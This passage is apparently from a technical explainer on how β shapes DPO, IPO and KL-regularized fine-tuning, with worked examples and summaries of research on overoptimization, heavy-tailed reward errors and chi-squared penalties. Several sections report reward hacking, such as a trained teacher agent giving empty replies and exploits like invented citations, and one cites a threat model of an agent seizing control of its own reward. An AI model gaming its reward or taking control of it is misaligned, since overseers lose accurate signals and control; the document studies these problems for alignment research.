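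Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three comparisons among three answers, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The model had one adjustable number per answer and trained for 18,000 steps. At every β they tried, DPO moved all the probability to A. They add that DPO drives the probability of an answer with no wins to zero, and that this case is much more common in real data, where many answers appear only once.

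### A bounded alternative and its costs

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the unbounded log-odds of a vote with the vote share. An answer's reward is its win rate against answers drawn from a sampling distribution μ, and the target distribution has the usual form with this reward. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1/β.

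Take two answers that μ draws equally often, and let p be the share of people who prefer A to B. Half of A's opponents are copies of A, against which it counts as winning half the time. A's win rate is therefore p/2 + 1/4, and B's is (1 − p)/2 + 1/4. The difference is p − 1/2, so the margin is

m = (p − 1/2)/β

IPO reaches this margin without estimating any win rates. For each comparison, it minimizes the squared distance between the margin of the preferred answer and c = 1/(2β). If m is the margin of A over B, the average loss is

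p(m − c)² + (1 − p)(m + c)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = (2p − 1)c, which is the same as (p − 1/2)/β.

| Share preferring A | DPO margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | IPO margin at β = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

With a neutral reference and unanimous votes for A, IPO gives A a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1, while DPO gives it 100% at both. Under IPO, β therefore controls the outcome again, but in units of win rate. When votes are close to even, DPO's margin is about four times IPO's at the same β, so a value tuned for one method does not carry over to the other.

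One drawback of IPO is that it barely distinguishes strong preferences from unanimous ones. Going from 90% to 100% adds only one nat at β = 0.1. This helps prevent overreaction when three annotators happen to agree, but it also limits how strongly the model favors a safe answer over a dangerous one when everyone prefers the safe answer for good reason.

Another drawback is that the result depends on which answers people compare. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30, and both almost always beat a third answer, C. If μ draws only A and B, their win rates differ by 0.2, and the margin at β = 0.1 is 2 nats. If 90% of the draws are C, the difference shrinks to about 0.02 and the margin to about 0.2 nats. DPO doesn't have this problem as long as people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for IPO, showing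 that under certain conditions on the preferences, drawing better answers more often widens the margins among the top answers and makes the model's output less varied.

They also proved that, for any fixed μ, IPO sometimes fails to give the top rank to an answer that beats every other answer. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 60 to 40, and B beats C 95 to 5. If μ draws all three equally often, B has a win rate of 0.62 and A has 0.57, so IPO ranks B first. If μ draws A 60% of the time and the others 20% each, A leads 0.54 to 0.53. These votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO would also rank B first if all pairs appeared equally often.

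Neither DPO nor IPO controls the whole distribution. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both limit only how far the ratio between the probabilities of two compared answers moves. If the data compare A with B but don't include C, then at any β a model can minimize the loss while giving C nearly all the probability, as long as it splits the rest between A and B in the right ratio.

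### Why do writers disagree about the direction of the knob?

Documentation for DPO software describes β in contradictory ways. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* says on the same page that β controls "the strength of the preference signal" and that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* combines both descriptions, saying that β "controls preference strength (higher = more conservative)". EasyDeL's *dpo config* states only that higher values make training focus more on matching preferences.

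Some of the disagreement is about notation. Chen and colleagues write β for the inverse temperature in IPO, so their large β does mean a sharp target. But even when β means the temperature, the direction depends on how long training lasts. If a share p of the votes favour w, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to the margin is

−β [ p − σ(βm) ]

When training starts, the margin m is zero and the slope is −β(p − 1/2), so a higher β makes the slope steeper. The slope falls to zero at the optimum, where a higher β means a smaller margin.

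Suppose, for simplicity, that training adjusts the margin directly and that each step moves it by the size of the slope. With votes split 90 to 10, the margins change as follows.

| Steps | Margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | Margin at β = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 22 | 2.2 |

For the first 60 steps, the run with the higher β is farther from the reference. The number of steps needed to cover a given fraction of the distance to the optimum is proportional to 1/β², so the β = 0.1 run needs about 100 times as many steps as the higher-β run. A developer who compares values of β in short runs could therefore conclude that a higher β moves the model farther from the reference, although at convergence it keeps the model closer.

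However, most developers do not use plain gradient steps. Adam, a standard optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, adding a small constant ε to the root to prevent division by zero. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes the gradient as β times a remaining factor h. β scales both the numerator and the square root, so it cancels, and the first steps are the same size at any β. In the example above, the β = 1 run would lose its early lead.

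The cancellation fails when the gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator. This happens when β falls below roughly

β_crit = ε / (typical size of h for that parameter)

Below β_crit, the steps shrink in proportion to β, as they do without Adam. For a model with 7 billion trained parameters and an h of total length 10, the typical h per parameter is about 0.00012, so with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, β_crit is about 0.00008. That is far below the usual range of β, but the threshold is higher for parameters with smaller gradients. The paper recommends estimating β_crit from the logs of the run because it varies a lot between models and stages of training.

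Adam removes only the constant factor. The remaining part, h, still weights each comparison by σ(−βm), which reduces the influence of pairs that the model already fits well. This weight is 0.5 at zero margin. At a margin of 10 nats, it falls to 0.00005 for β = 1, to 0.27 for β = 0.1 and only to 0.48 for β = 0.01. At a very low β, training therefore continues to weight all pairs almost equally. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without the weight can cause a language model to degenerate.

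Hugging Face's software records margins as βm rather than m. Two runs that have each moved 5 nats from the reference would therefore show margins of 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.05 at β = 0.01. A higher recorded margin can come from a higher β rather than a larger change in the model.

### Pollanen's sweep of 13 values

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) measured how β affects a model's abilities under a fixed training recipe. The study covered 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B). Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps, with four comparisons per step. It trained low-rank adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen.

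Fourteen short probes tested logic, arithmetic, output format, questions containing a negation, and resistance to false claims. The score on a probe is the model's log-probability per token for the correct response minus that for an incorrect one, so a positive score means the correct response is more likely per token.

The table shows selected results for Mistral-7B. The last column is the preference margin at the end of training, which Pollanen treats as the quantity that DPO optimizes.

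| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation | Preference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | −0.13 | 5.12 | 3.8 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | −1.11 | 3.75 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 3.83 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 3.67 | 4.5 |
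| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 |

Logic was positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, except at 0.009, where it was slightly negative. Arithmetic hardly changed, while the format score collapsed between 0.0005 and 0.001. The average jump in the preference margin from one training step to the next fell by 37% between 0.008 and 0.009, which Pollanen interprets as a sign of a sharp transition.

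The logic band rests on little evidence. At β = 0.006, the logic scores of five runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, about as large as the positive scores. Pollanen acknowledges that different seeds can give opposite signs near the edges of the band. The logic category also has only three probes. At β = 0.01 they scored −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, so the average is positive only because of one probe.

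The other models showed no such band. Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually and scored 1.08 on logic at β = 0.01. LLaMA-2-7B scored −0.95 at the same β, and its logic score stayed negative in a follow-up test at three learning rates spanning a factor of 20. Across LLaMA-2-7B's 13 runs, the final preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score, so choosing the run with the largest margin would tend to select one of the worst at logic. For Mistral-7B, the margin's correlation was 0.27 with logic, but −0.70 with format and −0.64 with negation.

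Pollanen describes LLaMA-2-7B's logic profile as flat, so the damage may have been small despite the correlation of −0.91. β also differed between the runs and could have affected both the margin and the logic, so the correlation does not show that a larger margin causes worse logic. The practical warning is still sound, because a developer who looks only at the margin cannot see either effect. Pollanen also reports that Mistral-7B did best on the GSM8K mathematics problems at β = 0.02 and describes its logic there as "strongly negative", although the score in the table is −0.02, which is close to zero.

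Pollanen describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", although a larger β keeps the target distribution closer to the reference. Mistral-7B's reported preference margin rose from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 8.3 at β = 0.1, which seems to support Pollanen's description. But if the reported margins include the factor β, as Hugging Face's do, the margin m without that factor fell from about 2,800 nats to 83 over the same range, with only one small rise along the way. In that case, the models trained at low β moved much farther from the reference, as the theory predicts.

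The order in which a model is trained at different values of β may affect its final scores. Pollanen trained two groups of Mistral-7B models, with five seeds each. One group trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for another 200. The second group ended with worse scores, although both finished at the same β.

| Probes | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
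|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that a period of training at higher β does lasting damage and advises against starting high and then lowering β. However, the second group also trained for twice as long, and no group trained at β = 0.01 for 400 steps, so the test cannot separate the effect of the higher β from that of the extra training. The extra training is a plausible cause, because a β of 0.02 has a flatter target than 0.01, and AdamW, the variant of Adam used in the study, should have largely cancelled the difference in gradient size.

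Five pairs of runs would be weak evidence even with that control. A rank-based test, which does not assume normally distributed differences, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The preprint reported lasting damage to logic and formatting, but the lay summary of a later version, *Capability Traps in DPO*, describes lasting damage to mathematics and formatting. The results are a good reason to test abilities directly and to repeat runs with several seeds. They are too limited to show that 0.01 is a special value, particularly for larger models, longer runs or training that updates all the weights.

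### When the model cannot represent the target

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, and low-rank adapters restrict them further. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the votes among those the model can represent, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can't represent the true reward, the result depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

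The example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The model being trained has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A is better than C by 1, and the implicit reward gap between them is βθ, so DPO sets θ to 1/β. At β = 5, θ is 0.2 and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the mean reward drops from 2 to 1.94. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.1, which favours B and raises the mean to 2.03.

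This failure occurs even with unlimited data, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and perfect optimization. Lowering β makes it worse, and at β = 1 the mean reward is 1.85. Raising β makes the drop in reward smaller, but the model still moves in the wrong direction. The DPO loss depends on θ only through βθ, so β affects the size of the θ that minimizes the loss but not its sign. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way at any β whenever comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data. Collecting more comparisons that involve B fixes the problem in this example. If nearly all comparisons were between A and B, DPO would choose θ = −0.1, as RLHF does.

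Tuning β can correct an error that is the same size for every pair, such as a uniform change in the annotators' precision. But one β cannot suit every pair when some annotators are more precise than others, or when some votes are unanimous by chance and others for good reason. Some methods therefore adjust β for each batch or pair, but they still cannot recover preferences missing from the data or let the model express a distribution outside its range.

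Gopalan and colleagues propose a different correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. These numbers can make up for the parts of the true reward that the model cannot represent. A penalty keeps them close to combinations that would not change the RLHF solution, so that training does not simply fit the votes by adjusting these numbers. For sufficiently large β, the exact version of the method recovers the RLHF solution to within a small error.

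AuxDPO was tested by training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. AuxDPO's lead was smaller when the training preferences were built from MMLU-Pro itself: DPO scored 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but the proofs apply to large β, where the model stays close to the reference. The accuracy figures also don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification.

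## What goes wrong when the target is too sharp?

A sharp target does harm when the proxy reward overrates some answers, because lowering β moves probability toward high-scoring answers whatever their true value. Suppose A, B and C in the three-answer example have true values of 0, 1 and −2, while their proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. C is then an exploit, an answer that scores well because of a flaw in the reward. It might be an invented citation that the reward model scores as if it were real.

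| β | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.63 | −0.94 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks at 0.42 near β = 0.8 and then drops, a pattern called overoptimization. Below β = 0.47, the target is worse than the reference model.

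As before, C overtakes B at β = 1/log 29, or about 0.30. The mean true value there is already −0.48, so the damage starts well before the exploit becomes the most likely answer. If the reference gave C a probability of one in a million, C would not overtake B until β fell to about 0.08. A reference that rarely produces exploits allows a lower β, but any positive probability causes the problem once β is low enough. Developers rarely know the true values, so they have to estimate the turning point from data.

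### How true reward rises and falls with divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements of this curve. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

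Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Here a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b how strongly the curve bends down. Both are fitted, and their values depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

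As the proxy models grew, b fell smoothly, so a larger reward model could withstand more optimization. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In the terms used here, their target was the limit as β approaches zero, and they stopped short of it only because training ended. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various sizes, the models earned more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, which they compare to stopping training early. β determined where a run ended on the curve of gold reward against divergence, but no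 value tested improved the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

Collecting new labels during training could improve the curve itself. Suppose a model covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

d (a − b log d + b log k)

Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69bd. This calculation assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

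### The same curve in DPO

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models and a simulated human. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, and proposed reasons why a KL penalty may not help.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops pushing two answers apart once β times the margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, and used GPT-4 to measure how often the model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

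Lower values of β let the models move farther from the reference. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. IPO was also less prone to it and stayed closer to the reference at the same β, as its bounded margins would suggest. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

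Most runs with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence grew. A developer could not have seen this decline in the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward classified preferences had no clear relation to the win rate. Correcting the objective for answer length, which models commonly exploit, changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

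Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers missing from the data, because a model can minimize DPO's loss while giving most of its probability to answers nobody compared. They tested this by training a small network on a tree of choices with a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability onto paths outside the data, and the two compared paths became less likely. DPO can therefore overoptimize even though it never queries a reward model about new answers.

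### When is any temperature safe?

Whether lowering β eventually does harm depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as r = v + e, where v is the true value and e is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the favourable case, v and e are independent across the reference model's answers, and both have light tails, so that extreme values are extremely rare. The target then multiplies the reference probabilities by

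exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) · exp(e/β)

Because this factor splits into one part for v and one for e, the two remain independent under the target. True values have the same distribution as under a perfect reward, so lowering β always raises their mean. If v and e are Gaussian with standard deviations σᵥ and σₑ, the mean true value rises by σᵥ²/β and the mean error by σₑ²/β. When σᵥ and σₑ are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

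Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that v has no upper limit. The sum Z must also be finite, or the target doesn't exist. An exponential tail counts as light under their definition, but it makes Z infinite once β is low enough. With Gaussian tails, Z stays finite at every β.

In the unfavourable case, the error has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Consider a model that copies the reference most of the time but, with probability 10/t, gives an answer whose proxy reward is above t. This adds about 10 or more to its mean proxy reward. If the reference gives such answers with probability P, the divergence is at most about

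(10/t) · log(1/P)

With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. For example, if P = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 at a threshold of a million. At the higher threshold, the model differs from the reference in only one answer out of 100,000, so its mean true value is practically the same. With a Gaussian tail, log(1/P) grows roughly as t², so the divergence rises with t and this method no longer works.

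Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the proxy reward arbitrarily high with almost no divergence, so the penalty cannot limit the objective at any β, and Z is infinite. Kwa and colleagues add that such models are only one family of models that score highly, and that the result depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward prevents this failure. But if large gains and losses are real, as in stock trading, clipping the reward removes the incentive to consider them.

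To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

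An automated search for high-scoring sequences also found no exploit that would raise the mean reward much with only a small KL divergence from Llama. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails in two small models are weak evidence about other rewards.

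If the tails are light, something else must explain why true reward falls. Gao and colleagues had already shown that independent Gaussian noise cannot cause a fall, and they attributed it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true value. The three-answer example has such dependence, because the worst answer has an error of 4 and the other two have errors of 0.

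A proxy's error can depend on the true value even if it averages zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues describe such a proxy, which is noisy only for answers within one standard deviation of the average. Strong selection for high scores then picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, instead of excellent answers. Light tails alone therefore do not make a low temperature safe.

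### Is a model close to an imitation close to people?

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference, but the reference is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can be close to the reference without being close to people. Imitation training makes the divergence KL(people‖reference) small and the penalty makes KL(model‖reference) small, but these do not limit KL(model‖people).

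Suppose people never insult a customer, but the reference does so 1% of the time because it was trained on too little data to rule insults out. The divergence of people from the reference is only 0.01 nats. If the trained model is allowed to diverge from the reference by 0.1 nats, it can insult 8% of customers, and at 4.6 nats it can insult all of them. In both cases its divergence from people is infinite.

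Cohen and colleagues prove that more data does little to solve this for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every computable explanation of its data and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. One such explanation is that people act as observed until a certain event first happens, then do whatever maximizes the reward. This explanation predicts the data from before the event exactly as well as the ordinary one, so no amount of that data can reduce its weight relative to the ordinary one.

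If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, switching to the reward-maximizing behaviour adds at most 20 log 2, or about 14 nats, to the KL divergence, however long that behaviour lasts. More data helps only by including simple events that had never happened before, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. The result matters when near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could obtain it by taking control of its own reward.

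They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the teacher's reference. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave the agent a strict KL budget for the whole conversation.

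With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which the reference model also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89%. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so behaviour can change a lot even when the divergence per token is low.

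A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference shows in roughly one of every 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent in even that small a share of real conversations, but they did not measure it. They acknowledge that no computer can run the ideal imitator in their theorem, and that the experiment does not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple.

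They still prefer KL to total variation, a measure based on the absolute differences between probabilities. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, even if the reference imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that actions that are impossible under the reference stay impossible.

Their remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. If one of those explanations is true, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people's actual behavior. The probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. When the paper appeared, no one had a practical way to compute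 such a reference.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful about imitative models. Like Korbak and colleagues, they treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a way to condition a predictive model. They consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. But they warn that a model may be predicting the output of another AI system instead of a person. Staying close to such a prediction would offer little protection.

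### Would a chi-squared penalty be safer?

Other researchers keep the reference and change the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(q‖p) = Σ p(y) [ q(y)/p(y) − 1 ]²

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio q/p, whereas chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily. At β = 0.25 in the three-answer example, the target's KL divergence is 2.7 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 41.

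Chi-squared is also more closely related to errors in the reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under q is at most its root-mean-square under p times √(1 + χ²). In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.4, so the limit at β = 0.25 is 0.4 × √42, or about 2.6. The actual average error is 2.57.

With a penalty of β/2 times χ², the best distribution is

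q(y) = p(y) · max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β )

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no answer's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1 + R/β, whereas KL allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). The table compares the two penalties, each at the β that gives the highest true value.

| Penalty | Best β | A | B | C | Mean true value |
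|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared | 0.31 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The exploit is about equally likely in both rows, but the chi-squared penalty moves nearly all the remaining probability to the good answer. The penalty works well here because the good answer is common under the reference and the exploit is rare. If the rare answer were the best one, the penalty would limit its probability just as strongly.

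A chi-squared penalty also prevents a model from exploiting heavy-tailed rewards, as long as the reward's variance is finite. The model that gives answers above a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built this idea into DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, χPO, replaces log(q/p) in the loss with q/p + log(q/p), which amounts to using both penalties. They proved that, with enough comparisons, the trained model does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover well. For DPO, comparable guarantees require the data to cover every model that training might produce.

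One of their examples has four answers:

- A safe answer has a true value of 0.5, and the reference gives it half the time.
- Two rare answers have true values of 1 and 0, and each has a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons.
- A filler answer has a value of 0 and the remaining probability.

There is about a 14% chance that the data include neither rare answer, and the learner may then mistake the worthless one for the best. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.032, DPO's target assigns more than 99.9% of the probability to the worthless answer, while χPO's target assigns 99% to the safe answer.

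Huang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that no β gives DPO a good trade-off in this example. At β = 0.145, DPO's target gives the safe answer 94% of the probability. But the margin for error is small, because halving that β raises the worthless answer's share to 50%. Their appendix has a more elaborate example meant to cover every β. For χPO, they suggest lowering β in proportion to 1/√n when the coverage is unknown.

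*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the chi-squared divergence from a definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the reference's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximize it blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

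Let ρ be the correlation, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

The proof treats the standardized proxy as ρ times the standardized true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − ρ². Moving to a new distribution can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

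In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.68 despite the exploit. At β = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.21 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.28. At β = 0.25, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement. To use the bound, a developer must estimate ρ, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this guarantee is weak in the worst case. Part of the chi-squared divergence comes simply from raising the proxy reward, and it should not count as room for error. Their version trains against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which gives

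true gain ≥ ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

At β = 1 in the example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.21 to 0.28 standard deviations, the same as the actual gain. The guarantee can come this close because the example has only three answers, which leaves little room for a worse reward. Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results than with Laidlaw's method in five test environments. The correlation doesn't limit how bad an action can be if the reference never takes it, so the guarantee applies only to behaviour the reference sometimes shows.

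The evidence that chi-squared beats KL for language models is limited. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, KL reached 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, but either penalty was clearly much better than none. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of settings.

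For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes in action can gradually lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurred. This scored −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared, better than the reference's −72,600. Penalizing only changes in action probabilities scored −73,400 with KL and −74,800 with chi-squared, slightly worse than the reference.

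## What goes wrong when the target is too flat?

A flat target leaves probability on answers with low reward. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are harmful, and each has a reward 1 lower than a harmless answer. The odds of a harmful answer under the target are then (0.01/0.99) · exp(−1/β).

| β | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 1,400 |
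| 0.25 | 185 |
| 0.108 | 1 |

The exponential weight is positive at any β above zero, so the target always gives harmful outputs some probability. To cut their odds by a factor F, β must equal the reward gap divided by log F. A hard filter, like the ban on curses that Korbak and colleagues describe, sets their probability in the target to zero, which no finite reward can do. But a language model can only approximate that target, because it usually gives every token some probability (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Guaranteeing that no harmful output gets through therefore requires a check outside the model.

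### One excellent answer against many mediocre ones

Mediocre answers can also crowd out a good one by sheer number. Suppose one excellent answer has a reward of 1, N mediocre answers have a reward of 0, and the reference gives them all the same probability. The excellent answer's share of the target is

exp(1/β) / ( exp(1/β) + N )

The excellent answer gets more than half the probability only if β is below the reward gap divided by log N, which is 1/log N in this example. The threshold is 0.14 with a thousand rivals and 0.07 with a million. Against a million rivals, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the excellent answer's probability from 2% to 99.8%. Even at β = 0.1, the excellent answer is 22,000 times as likely as any single rival, so comparing answers in pairs would not reveal the problem.

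Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, studied the same effect in reinforcement learning. They proved that the reward an agent can lose to an entropy bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. Their alternative replaces the bonus β H(q) with

(β/2) · ( 1 − Σ q(y)² )

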